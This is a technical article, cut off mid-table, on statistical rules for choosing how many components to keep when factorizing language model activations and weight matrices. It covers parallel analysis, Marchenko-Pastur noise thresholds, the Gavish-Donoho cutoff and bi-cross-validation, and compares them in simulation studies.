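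In *GENSTRAT*, a study of strategic reasoning, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models play 50 computer-generated betting games against one another and estimated each model's strength on each game. One factor accounted for 38% of the variance in those strengths, compared with 33% at the 95th percentile for noise alone. The factor passed (p = 0.003), but its margin over that threshold was only 5 percentage points, whereas its margin over an equal split among 12 components, about 8% each, was about 30 points. The next factor accounted for 16% of the variance and failed because its threshold under the null model was 18%.

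Shadarevian and colleagues built their null model by resampling the matches instead of shuffling columns. They measured how much the estimates varied by chance and used that variation as the noise. This preserves any correlation between the estimation errors, which shuffling would destroy. To test for a second factor, they added the first one back into the null data to check whether the scores contained more than one factor plus noise. They caution that with only 50 games, the test could miss weaker patterns.

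On small benchmark collections, parallel analysis can also reject a component that the Kaiser rule would keep. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the second eigenvalue for a set of six benchmarks was 1.49, above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. Parallel analysis rejected it because the 95th percentile across 10,000 shuffles was 1.92.

### What to expect on activations

None of these studies applies parallel analysis to a language model's activations, and it is unclear how often interpretability researchers do so. But activations depart from the method's assumptions in known ways, and we can work out the effects.

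The simplest issue is sample size. The correction for chance that makes parallel analysis valuable on six benchmarks has almost no effect when rows vastly outnumber columns, and activation data can have millions of rows and only hundreds or thousands of columns. With 768 rescaled columns and 7.68 million independent rows, the eigenvalues of the shuffled data all lie between about 0.98 and 1.02, so parallel analysis gives nearly the same answer as the Kaiser rule, which uses a threshold of exactly 1.

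A dimension with very high variance can make the procedure stop at the first component. Suppose one column has variance 100 and is unrelated to two others, which have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The real eigenvalues are about 100, 1.9 and 0.1. Shuffling does not change the large column's variance, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is also about 100. The first component therefore usually fails, and the procedure stops before testing the second, whose eigenvalue of 1.9 is far above the shuffled value of about 1. Rescaling every column to variance 1 avoids this, but the resulting rank is for the rescaled data, not the original activations.

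Correlation between neighbouring tokens causes the opposite error, making parallel analysis keep spurious components. Shuffling removes the correlation between tokens as well as the correlation between columns. In an extreme case, noise in 768 columns stays exactly the same for ten tokens at a time. A sample of 7,680 tokens then contains only 768 independent readings, and the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 4. Shuffling moves the repeated values into different rows, and the largest eigenvalue drops to about 1.7. About 170 of the original noise components exceed 1.7, so parallel analysis keeps all of them and more. Real neighbouring tokens are only partly alike, so the error should be smaller. An analyst can reduce it by sampling tokens that are far apart or by shuffling whole blocks of consecutive tokens. Dobriban mentions a genetics study that shuffled its own data in blocks.

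Parallel analysis may also keep a component that describes only a handful of tokens when the activations have heavy tails. Very large activations, like those that Zaher and colleagues trimmed, make columns correlate if they fall on the same tokens in each. Rank PA would limit their influence, but, as with rescaling, the number of components it returns applies to a transformed matrix rather than the original.

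Superposition is a deeper problem, because parallel analysis detects only correlations between columns. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart. If each feature is active on a third of the tokens, always with the same strength and never together with another, the two columns have equal variance and zero correlation, just like unrelated noise. Parallel analysis will usually keep no components even though the model represents three features, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the layer represents nothing. Parallel analysis also can't return a number above d, so it can't set the width of an overcomplete dictionary.

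## Marchenko-Pastur thresholds for noise

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the size of noise eigenvalues by formula instead of by shuffling. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published it in 1967 for the simplest kind of noise, and deterministic parallel analysis uses a general form of it.

### The law and the noise edge

Suppose every entry of the activation matrix X is independent noise with mean zero and variance s². Every direction then has the same true variance, so with unlimited tokens all d eigenvalues would equal s². With n tokens they spread out, and the spread depends on the ratio g = d/n. The Marchenko-Pastur law states that, as n and d grow with g fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval

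from s²(1 − √g)² to s²(1 + √g)²

The upper end of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution is the noise edge. The noise need not be normally distributed. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the noise entries are independent, share one variance and have a finite fourth moment, which excludes very heavy tails.

For activations with d = 768:

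| Tokens | g | Lowest noise eigenvalue | Noise edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.384 | 0.14 s² | 2.62 s² |
| 7,680 | 0.1 | 0.47 s² | 1.73 s² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000768 | 0.95 s² | 1.06 s² |

PCA on 2,000 tokens of pure noise finds a direction whose measured variance is more than 2.5 times the true variance of any direction.

In a finite matrix, the largest noise eigenvalue varies a little around the edge, following the Tracy-Widom distribution. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) adds a margin to the edge to allow for this variation. For 768 dimensions and 2,000 tokens, a threshold that noise exceeds 10% of the time is only about 0.006 s² above the edge.

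### When a real component becomes visible

Now suppose a real component adds variance v along one direction, on top of the noise. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché showed in 2005 that a component can be real and still leave no trace in the top eigenvalue. This is the BBP transition. If v is below √g · s², the top eigenvalue sits at the noise edge, just as it would with no component at all. Above that limit, it separates from the noise and settles near

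(s² + v)(1 + g s²/v)

The direction that PCA returns also changes at the limit. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) gives the classical formula for the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the estimated one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation:

(1 − g s⁴/v²) / (1 + g s²/v)

At v = √g · s² this is zero. With 768 dimensions and 2,000 tokens, the limit is 0.62 s², and the formulas give:

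| Added variance v | Top eigenvalue | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s² | 2.62 s² | 0 |
| 0.7 s² | 2.63 s² | 0.14 |
| 1 s² | 2.77 s² | 0.45 |
| 2 s² | 3.58 s² | 0.76 |
| 5 s² | 6.46 s² | 0.91 |

The component that adds 0.7 s² passes the noise edge, but its estimated direction is 68 degrees from the true one. An analyst who interpreted that direction would be interpreting mostly noise, even though the component is real.

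These formulas hold for infinitely large matrices but work well for small ones. Nishikawa and colleagues simulated 100-by-200 matrices with two known components and found that the predicted squared cosines differed from the actual ones by only 0.001.

### The Gavish-Donoho threshold

Components just above the edge are what Owen and Wang call harmful, because their estimated directions are so poor. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, worked out where keeping a component starts to help. In terms of eigenvalues, and for g up to 1, their rule keeps a component if its eigenvalue exceeds

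s² · [2(1 + g) + 8g / (1 + g + √(1 + 14g + g²))]

For a square matrix this is 16/3, or about 5.33 s², compared with a noise edge of 4 s². (The title gives the square root because the paper works with singular values.)

The square case shows why the threshold has to be higher than the edge. At the detection limit, the true component has a squared size of 1, in units of the noise, while its estimate has a squared size of 4. The two point in unrelated directions, so their squared sizes add up to an error of 5 if the estimate is kept, compared with 1 if it is dropped. Gavish and Donoho proved that, in the limit of large matrices, no other fixed cutoff gives a lower error at any signal strength.

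With 768 dimensions, the threshold is 3.55 s² for 2,000 tokens and 2.00 s² for a million. Beyond that, more tokens leave the threshold near 2 s², while the noise edge falls towards s². With many tokens, PCA estimates the direction almost exactly, so the trade-off is the same as in the earlier example with three known axes, where keeping a component helps only if the component itself adds more than s² of variance.

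### How rare a feature can be

The same formulas show when PCA loses a rare feature. Suppose a feature has its own direction and is active on a fraction p of tokens, always with magnitude a. It adds variance p(1 − p)a² along that direction, or about pa² when p is small. It passes the detection limit when

p > √(d/n) · s²/a²

Take d = 768 and a² = 100 s², so an active feature stands ten standard deviations above the noise.

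| Tokens | Lowest p above the detection limit | Active tokens at that p | Lowest p above the Gavish-Donoho threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.62% | 12 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028% | 277 | 1.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0028% | 2,771 | 1.0% |

Detecting a feature that is ten times rarer takes 100 times more tokens. But the Gavish-Donoho threshold rejects this feature if it is active on less than about 1% of tokens, and adding more tokens barely changes that cutoff.

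The two thresholds are far apart. With a million tokens, a feature active on 0.1% of them adds 0.1 s² of variance. Its eigenvalue is 1.11 s², above the edge of 1.06 s², and the squared cosine is 0.92, so PCA recovers the direction well. The Gavish-Donoho rule still discards it. That is correct if the goal is to minimize reconstruction error, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour would lose a feature that was unmistakable on 1,000 tokens.

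The calculation makes several approximations:

- It uses formulas for very large matrices. At 2,000 tokens, the number of active tokens also varies by chance, typically between about 9 and 16 when the average is 12.
- It treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens are correlated.
- It gives the feature a constant magnitude. If the magnitude varies, the average of its square takes the place of a².
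- It treats everything else in the activations as noise with the same variance in every direction.
- It gives the feature a direction unrelated to any other strong component. Under superposition, PCA may return a mixture of features.

The result is therefore a rough lower limit on how common a feature must be for PCA to notice it.

### Estimating the noise in weight matrices

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied these thresholds to weight matrices. The law suits weights better than activations in one respect, because weights start out random. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) note in *Small Singular Values Matter* that the singular values of an untrained matrix match the law precisely, so departures from it show where training changed the matrix. The two dimensions of the weight matrix replace d and n, so g depends on the model's architecture, and the analyst cannot shrink it by collecting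 more data.

The analyst still has to estimate s². The variance of all the entries would be too high because it includes the signal. Gavish and Donoho instead use the median singular value, which a few large components hardly affect, and divide it by the median the law predicts for s² = 1. For a square matrix, their cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value.

Nishikawa and colleagues compared two other estimates. One drops the largest 20% and smallest 20% of the singular values and fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to the rest. The other smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the law's curve to it. They applied both to the first layer of a small image classifier, which has 1,024 singular values. When the network was trained to recognize handwritten digits, 51 singular values passed the threshold with the first estimate and 47 with the second. When it was trained on the harder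 task of recognizing objects in photographs, 226 passed with the first and 260 with the second.

Noise can sometimes be measured directly. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), a study of a training algorithm, computes gradients on separate parts of the same batch of data and subtracts one from another, which cancels the shared signal and leaves noise. The paper says the resulting edge is not an exact boundary between signal and noise, and is not a reason to discard what lies below it. Repeating a measurement of activations does not reveal noise in this way, because the same model normally gives the same activations for the same text.

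The estimate of s² can determine most of the result. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, studied 11 language models and found far more passing components than the other groups. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values passed in each query matrix and 1,392 in each value matrix. (Query matrices help decide which earlier tokens a model attends to, and value matrices determine what it takes from them.)

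Their estimate of the noise variance divides the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter side. For a square matrix, this gives about a third of the true variance. With the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of a pure-noise matrix would exceed the threshold, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096. Most of the reported count could therefore be noise that passes because the threshold is too low.

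The same problem affects one of their main comparisons. They report that value matrices have 6 to 27 times fewer passing components in models whose attention heads share keys and values, but these matrices are also smaller and less square. In LLaMA-3-8B, the value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, and 219 components passed. About 140 would pass in a pure noise matrix of that shape, compared with 1,290 for the square matrix, so the change in shape alone would cut the count about ninefold.

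### Removing what falls below the threshold

If everything below a threshold is noise, deleting it should do little harm. The clearest success is in *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), which applies the Gavish-Donoho threshold to the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, rather than to the weights themselves. For one matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of the change's 3,072 singular values were above the threshold.

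Across two models and seven tasks, deleting the rest of the change preserved 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. It also restored about 81% of the performance that the models had lost on other benchmarks during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had improved scores on some other benchmarks, and only 73% of those gains remained, so some of the deleted part was evidently useful.

Dewage and colleagues tested full weight matrices. Deleting all the components above their threshold in Mistral-7B reduced its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9% (guessing would score 25%). Deleting a similar number of components from below the threshold did less damage, but not always much less. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting a random selection of just over half the components below the threshold reduced the MMLU score from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting about a quarter of the components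 below the threshold in the value matrices reduced it from 66.0% to 25.4%. This damage is more surprising if the threshold is too low, because the components below it are then also well below the true edge.

Dewage and colleagues conclude that the components below the threshold contain some learned structure. That may be right, but damage after deletion doesn't prove that training shaped the deleted components, because a network can also depend on random directions. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with two of its layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. When they deleted components making up 80% of the sum of the singular values in those layers, accuracy fell to chance, because the later layers had learned to use the random layers' outputs. Deleting the same share from the same layers of a fully trained network only lowered accuracy from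 53.5% to 50%. Components that match the Marchenko-Pastur law are therefore not always safe to delete.

Staats and colleagues also found learned structure among the smallest singular values. In several matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama, some singular values lay below the lower edge of the noise interval, and their directions lined up with the main directions of the activations. In two kinds of Pythia matrix, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt performance more than deleting a tenth from the middle. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning severely reduced accuracy, but deleting it before fine-tuning had little effect. Training can shrink a direction as well as strengthen it, so a rule that checks only the upper edge can miss learned directions with small singular values.

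For pruning, the threshold seems most useful as a rough guide. Berlyand and colleagues removed half the weights of an image model with 85.1% accuracy and retrained it briefly. Accuracy was 81.7% when they removed the smallest weights and 82.6% when they used the threshold to choose which weights to remove. It was 83.3% when they used the threshold only to set how much to remove from each layer and then restored the most useful weights. When they removed just 10% of the weights, using the threshold gave no advantage.

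### Where trained networks break the assumptions

The law fits some layers better than others. In the image model that Berlyand and colleagues pruned, one matrix had 99.7% of its spectrum inside the fitted noise interval and matched the law closely, while another had 73% inside and matched it badly. Staats and colleagues found that attention output matrices mostly stayed close to the law, while query matrices departed from it much more. Some of the favourable evidence comes from selected cases. Nishikawa and colleagues chose three small networks for which earlier tests had already ruled out heavy-tailed spectra, which have no clear edge.

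Attention matrices can clearly violate the equal-variance assumption. Dewage and colleagues found rows and columns with unusually large weights, including one row of LLaMA-2-7B's output matrices that stood out in all 32 layers. Unequal variance can push pure noise above the Marchenko-Pastur edge. Suppose half of 768 activation dimensions contain independent noise of variance 1.8 and the other half noise of variance 0.2. With a million tokens, an analyst who uses the average variance of 1 would put the edge at 1.06, and all 384 noisier dimensions would be counted as signal. Rescaling each dimension to variance 1 fixes this example, but not cases where the unequal variances lie along directions that mix many dimensions.

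In a heavy-tailed matrix, a single extreme entry can produce its own component. An entry of size b adds variance b²/n along its column, which exceeds the detection limit when b is more than (nd)^(1/4) times s. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that takes an entry 64 standard deviations from zero. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such components in networks whose test accuracy collapses late in training. Shuffling the entries of the weight matrix does not remove them, so they come from a few huge weights rather than a pattern among the weights. Moderately heavy tails do less harm. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) notes that the weights of well-trained networks typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution but still meets the law's conditions.

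The correlation between tokens that distorts parallel analysis also violates the Marchenko-Pastur law's independence assumption. Even in the simplified model of token sequences in *How Does Attention Help?*, the noise follows the plain Marchenko-Pastur law only as the vocabulary becomes infinitely large, because tokens from a finite vocabulary repeat.

### Why nearly every direction passes when tokens are plentiful

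With enough tokens, the noise edge stops being selective even if the tokens are independent. As n grows, the noise interval shrinks towards s², and each sample eigenvalue approaches the true variance along its direction. The law assumes that all noise directions have the same variance, s². In real activations, some directions vary slightly more than others all the way down the spectrum, so the only candidate for s² is the smallest eigenvalue. With enough tokens, every direction with even slightly more variance is significantly above it.

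Suppose the true eigenvalues of 768-dimensional activations are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768. With a million tokens, the number of components that pass depends mainly on how the analyst sets s²:

| s² set to | Pass the noise edge | Pass the Gavish-Donoho threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | about 730 | about 380 |
| Median eigenvalue | about 360 | about 190 |
| Average eigenvalue | about 100 | about 50 |

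The Gavish-Donoho threshold keeps fewer components because it requires each one to have at least twice the noise variance, but it depends on s² just as much. Nothing in this spectrum is noise, so no choice of s² is correct, and each choice only sets how much variation the analyst ignores.

In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) made this choice openly when using the noise edge to compress networks. The method fits the law to a layer's activations, keeps only the directions above the edge, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. It shrank BERT-base by 81% and raised its accuracy by 1.8% on average across three language tasks. Ettori compared several percentiles of the eigenvalues as starting values for s². Percentiles near the median best balanced size and accuracy, while higher ones removed too much. The number of directions kept was therefore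 tuned for compression, and retraining could make up for useful directions that were removed.

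## Bi-cross-validation, and how the four rules compare when the answer is known

Cross-validation, the usual protection against overfitting, fits a model to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Holding out only tokens doesn't work for choosing a rank, so bi-cross-validation holds out dimensions as well.

### Why holding out tokens is not enough

To reconstruct a held-out token x, PCA projects x itself onto k directions learned from other tokens, whereas a regression model has to predict a held-out value without using it. Adding a direction never moves the projection farther from x, and at k = d the projection equals x. The held-out error therefore falls to zero as k grows, just as the training error does.

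Suppose the tokens are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions. The true signal is zero, so the best rank is zero. With k directions, the squared distance between the reconstruction and the true signal averages k, so each added direction makes the estimate worse. Yet each one appears to help, because the held-out error averages 768 − k.

Earlier statisticians tried hiding single entries of the matrix. In 1978 Svante Wold hid scattered entries, which requires a fitting method that can handle gaps. In 1982 Eastment and Krzanowski predicted each entry by combining two SVDs, one computed without its row and the other without its column. The prediction error usually still falls steadily as k grows. Their method also leaves the sign of each component undetermined, and they set the sign from the full data, including the hidden entry. Ruben Gabriel avoided both problems in 2002 by removing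 the row and the column together. Owen and Perry extended his method from single entries to blocks in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*.

### Predicting a hidden block

Bi-cross-validation splits the tokens into two groups and the dimensions into two groups, which cuts X into four blocks:

| | Hidden dimensions | Visible dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out tokens** | A | B |
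| **Other tokens** | C | D |

The method then works as follows:

1. Fit a rank-k SVD to D.
2. Predict A as B · D⁺ · C, where D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the rank-k fit. (It inverts the k singular values that the fit keeps and leaves the rest at zero.)
3. Add up the squared differences between A and the prediction.
4. Repeat with other blocks in the role of A, and choose the k with the lowest total.

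If X has rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) and we hide the 2, then B is 4, C is 3 and D is 6. The rank-1 prediction is 4 · (1/6) · 3 = 2, which is exact, while the rank-0 prediction is 0, with a squared error of 4. Owen and Perry prove that the rank-k prediction is exact when X and D both have rank k.

Suppose instead that the four numbers are unrelated, with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 0.5), and the 1 is hidden. Rank 1 predicts 2 · (1/0.5) · (−1) = −4, a squared error of 25. Rank 0 predicts 0, a squared error of 1, so here the unnecessary component increases the error.

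The procedure amounts to a regression, fitted on the other tokens, of the hidden dimensions on the main components of the visible ones. The method then applies that relationship to the held-out tokens. The noise in A is independent of the prediction, so it adds the same amount to the expected error at every k, and differences in expected error between ranks reflect how well each rank recovers the signal. Bi-cross-validation therefore targets the predictive count rather than the generating count.

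This method also relies on the noise being independent. If neighbouring tokens share some of their noise, the method can use a token in D to predict the noise in a held-out neighbour, and may then keep spurious components. Holding out whole documents reduces this risk.

### How much to hold out

The size of the hidden block affects the answer. Suppose the data are pure noise with variance 1, and D has n₁ rows and d₁ columns. By Owen and Perry's calculation, fitting one component then raises the average squared error per entry by about

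1 / (√n₁ + √d₁)²

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, this penalty is 1/3,200 when the hidden block is 200 by 200 and 1/800 when it is 800 by 800. Smaller holdouts penalize a spurious component less, which makes overfitting more likely.

Large holdouts underfit because D contains too little of a real component. Hiding half the rows and half the columns leaves about a quarter of the component's squared size in D but only halves the detection limit. To be detected, the component must therefore have a total squared size twice the limit for the full matrix. If the analyst hides 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns, it must be five times that limit.

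Owen and Perry recommend splitting both the tokens and the dimensions into two or three groups. Owen and Wang use a more exact rule that Perry derived later. If ρ is the share of all entries that fall in D, and g = d/n as before, the rule is

√ρ = √2 / (√q + √(q + 3)), where q = (√g + 1/√g)² / 4

As the matrix grows, the rank that bi-cross-validation selects with this holdout approaches the best rank for recovering the signal. For a square matrix, D should contain about 47% of the rows and 47% of the columns, which is 22% of the entries.

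The advice changes for long, thin matrices. For a million tokens with 768 dimensions, the formula gives ρ = 0.15%. Owen and Wang make D as square as they can, which here means hiding one dimension at a time and fitting the SVD to only about 1,530 tokens. Using so little data is meant to keep bi-cross-validation from selecting components that make the reconstruction worse. With plenty of data, it would select them because its regression step scales down the contribution of an unreliable component, while an ordinary rank-k reconstruction includes it at full size.

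The rank also can't exceed the number of dimensions in D. Hiding half of 768 dimensions limits the answer to 384.

### Extending the method to NMF

The same four blocks work for NMF. The analyst fits D as the product of two non-negative matrices, W for the codes and H for the dictionary. Fitting B with H held fixed gives codes for the held-out tokens, and fitting C with W held fixed gives dictionary entries for the held-out dimensions. The product of these codes and entries predicts A. The two extra fits can allow negative numbers, which is simpler, or forbid them, which matches NMF more closely.

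Owen and Perry tested this on word counts for 3,893 journal abstracts in three subject areas. They fitted a three-topic model to the real counts, added a small constant to every expected count, and generated new random counts from the result. The constant raised the true rank of the expected counts to four, but three components recovered them best. Bi-cross-validation chose three when they split the rows and columns into two or three groups each. With five groups, it chose the true rank of four, but the error was about 50% higher.

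The two versions of the extra fits can give different ranks on real data. For the answers of 3,778 students to 260 test questions, the version that allowed negative numbers gave 11 components and the version that forbade them gave 17. The ordinary SVD method gave 14 and predicted the hidden answers better than either, even though an SVD can predict values that no answer could take. NMF may not find the best fit at a given rank, so some of the variation in its error may come from the fitting algorithm.

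### Components that earn no credit

A matrix of zeros with a single 1 in the top left corner, which Owen and Perry call a spike matrix, has rank 1. If the analyst hides that corner, D contains only zeros and the prediction is 0, so rank 1 has the same error as rank 0. The same thing happens with a stripe, in which one entire row is 1 and the rest is 0. A component confined to one row or column can't reduce the error, because once the analyst hides that row or column, no data remain to estimate it from.

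Owen and Perry mostly regard this as an advantage, because a single corrupted entry shouldn't count as structure. They also warn that the method may choose too low a rank when the data contain many small, tight clusters, such as groups of near-duplicate rows.

In an activation matrix, each row is a token and each column is a dimension. Bi-cross-validation therefore ignores a feature that is active on only one token in the sample or that the model stores in only one neuron. The first case stops mattering once a feature is active on a handful of tokens. With ten active tokens, a random half-and-half split puts them all on the same side only about 0.2% of the time.

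Strength is a bigger obstacle for rare features. Take the earlier example of a feature whose activations are ten standard deviations above the noise, in a million tokens with 768 dimensions, and assume that its direction is spread over many dimensions. The same large-matrix formulas give these approximate limits:

| Rule | Lowest share of tokens | Active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise edge | 0.028% | 277 |
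| Bi-cross-validation, half the tokens and dimensions hidden | 0.08% | 800 |
| Bi-cross-validation, Perry's holdout | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Gavish-Donoho threshold | 1.0% | 10,000 |

Perry's holdout gives the same limit as the Gavish-Donoho threshold because both are designed to minimize reconstruction error. The simpler half-and-half split keeps features more than ten times rarer than those two rules do. An auditor would usually prefer to keep those features, but few readers of the resulting rank would realize how much it depended on the holdout.

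Owen and Perry suggest that analysts who want to keep concentrated components multiply X on both sides by random rotations, which leave the singular values unchanged but spread every component over all the rows and columns. Rotating 768 dimensions is easy and is enough to keep a feature stored in one neuron. Fully rotating a million tokens requires a matrix with a trillion entries, and it would make a single outlier token count as structure again. Owen and Wang avoid rotation because a very concentrated factor can look the same as noise when noise levels differ between variables.

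### What a version for sparse autoencoders would need

Checking an SAE on held-out tokens has the same weakness as checking PCA that way, because the encoder sees the token it has to reconstruct. A bi-cross-validated SAE would have to infer its code from only some of the dimensions:

1. Rotate the activations, then divide the dimensions into visible and hidden ones.
2. Train an SAE of width m on the visible dimensions of the training tokens.
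3. Freeze the SAE, and use regression on the same tokens to learn how each latent affects the hidden dimensions.
4. Encode the visible dimensions of new tokens, predict their hidden dimensions and record the error.
5. Repeat for other splits and other widths.

Owen and Perry describe a similar case for k-means, which is a dictionary with exactly one latent active on each row, always with strength 1. They note that their method applies to k-means much as it does to NMF, and they expect the method to miss clusters with fewer rows than the holdout.

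Superposition makes the SAE version harder. In the earlier example, three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the analyst hides the second coordinate, the second and third features both appear as −0.5, and the visible coordinate doesn't determine whether the hidden one is 0.87 or −0.87. A dictionary with the correct three latents then predicts the hidden coordinate no better than an empty dictionary. Hiding only a few of 768 dimensions would reduce this ambiguity but also make the test less demanding, since the encoder would see almost the whole token.

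Even a working version would only protect against latents that come from noise. The spurious latent for "French legal text", for example, replaces two real features because this lowers the sparsity penalty. It would predict the hidden dimensions as well as the two separate latents do, so the test would not reject it.

### Finding the true count

In a simulation, a rule can select the true number of components and still recover the signal badly, or recover the signal well with the wrong number, so the two goals need separate scores. Studies in psychology have mostly scored whether a rule selects the true number.

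Zwick and Velicer published the best-known comparison in 1986. They generated 480 data sets, varying the sample size, the number of variables, the number of components and how closely the variables followed their components. Subotić (2013), in *Pregled metoda za utvrđivanje broja faktora i komponenti (u EFA i PCA)*, a Serbian-language review of these methods, reports how often each rule found the correct number:

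| Rule | Weak components | Strong components | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 84.2% | 99.6% | Too many |
| Minimum average partial | 67.5% | 97.1% | Too few |
| Elbow, judged by eye | 41.7% | 71.2% | Too many |
| Kaiser rule | 0% | 43.8% | Too many |

The minimum average partial test removes components one at a time and stops when the remaining correlations between variables are smallest on average. The elbow rule rarely overshot by more than two components. When the components were weak, the Kaiser rule overshot by at least three every time.

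A larger study by Ruscio and Roche (2012), summarized in Courtney's *Determining the Number of Factors to Retain in EFA* (2013), used 10,000 data sets with up to five factors. Parallel analysis was correct 76.4% of the time, the minimum average partial test 59.6% and the Kaiser rule 8.8%. The study also included two automatic versions of the elbow rule. One looks for the point where the slope changes most abruptly and was correct 45.9% of the time. The other compares the slopes along the curve in a different way and was correct 74.0% of the time. "The elbow" in an analyst's report can therefore mean a rule nearly as accurate as parallel analysis or one that is wrong more than half the time.

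Ruscio and Roche's own method, comparison data, was the most accurate, at 87.1%. It simulates data with one factor, two factors and so on, and chooses the number that best reproduces the real eigenvalues. It agreed with parallel analysis on 78.1% of the data sets, and when they agreed, they were correct 92.2% of the time. This implies that when they disagreed, comparison data was correct about 69% of the time and parallel analysis about 20%. Agreement between rules is useful evidence, but these two both rely on simulated eigenvalues, so they can make the same mistakes.

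The null model may be one reason for the difference. Critics of parallel analysis, whose objection Debelak and Tran (2016) explain in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*, point out that it always compares the data with a model that has no factors. This comparison is right for the first factor but not for the second, because by then the analyst has already accepted that one factor exists. A newer version adds the accepted factors to the simulated data before testing the next one.

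Changing the procedure doesn't always help. *Determining the number of factors using parallel analysis* compared 13 versions of the method, and the traditional one did best in most conditions. Its accuracy was still unsatisfactory when the factors were strongly correlated and had weak effects on the variables. This matters for activations because a model's features often occur together.

Neither Zwick and Velicer nor Ruscio and Roche tested bi-cross-validation or a Marchenko-Pastur threshold. Parallel analysis offers some indirect evidence about the threshold, since *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view* shows that parallel analysis is equivalent to a test based on the Tracy-Widom distribution for the first component, though not for later ones.

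### Recovering the signal

Owen and Perry scored each rule by how close its low-rank estimate came to the true signal. In their smaller simulation, with 50 rows and 40 columns, the signal and noise had the same total size. The Eastment-Krzanowski method almost always chose about 20 components, the most it could choose, although the best rank was 10 in one design and 3 or 4 in the other. Gabriel's method chose slightly too many components.

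Their larger simulation used 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. In one design the signal had 50 equally strong components, and in the other each singular value was half the one before. The signal's total squared size was 100%, 10% or 1% of the noise's. The table gives the average rank that bi-cross-validation chose over ten runs, for each of three hidden-block sizes.

| Components | Signal | Best rank | 200 × 200 hidden | 500 × 500 hidden | 800 × 800 hidden |
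|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.9 |
| 50 equal | 10% | 0 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 equal | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halving | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Halving | 10% | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Halving | 1% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Hiding half the rows and columns gave the lowest possible error in all 60 matrices. The second row shows that the two goals can require very different numbers of components. All 50 components are real, and each is twice as strong as the detection limit, but their estimated directions are so poor that the best estimate of the signal leaves them all out. The smallest holdout came closest to the true count, with 42.6 components, but had the largest error of the six methods that Owen and Perry compared.

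These simulations used normal noise with equal variance everywhere. Owen and Wang ran a harder test with 18,000 data sets and noise that could differ between variables. They adapted the fitting method to estimate each variable's noise, rescale the data, fit the components, and then re-estimate the noise from what was left. They stopped after three rounds because more rounds can drive one variable's estimated noise to zero. With mildly unequal noise and the best rank for each method, the adapted method gave about 19% less error on average than a plain SVD.

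Every data set had eight true factors, in one of six mixtures of strengths. Factors could be undetectable, harmful, useful or "strong", meaning that their share of the variance stays fixed as more variables are added. The score was the percentage by which a rule's error exceeded the error at the best possible rank, so 100% means twice the error. The table gives each rule's average extra error in its worst scenario.

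| Rule | Equal noise | Mildly unequal | Strongly unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-cross-validation | 29% | 37% | 62% |
| Random-matrix rule | 12% | 245% | 210% |
| Parallel analysis | 199% | 289% | 366% |
| Eigenvalue gap | 141% | 242% | 228% |
| Eigenvalue ratio | 4,961% | 2,502% | 1,562% |

The random-matrix rule estimates how many factors exceed the detection limit, assuming equal noise. It did best when that assumption held. The gap and ratio rules, like the elbow, look for a drop between neighbouring eigenvalues, but they do so numerically. The gap rule finds the last large drop, and the ratio rule finds the largest proportional drop. When a few factors are very strong, the largest proportional drop can come in the middle of them, and the ratio rule then discards strong factors along with weak ones.

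The next table gives the average number of factors each rule chose in 500-by-500 matrices with mildly unequal noise. These averages show what kind of mistake each rule makes, which the worst cases don't. Each mixture is written as the numbers of strong, useful, harmful and undetectable factors, in that order.

| Mixture | Best rank | Bi-cross-validation | Parallel analysis | Random-matrix rule | Eigenvalue gap |
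|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 1, 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
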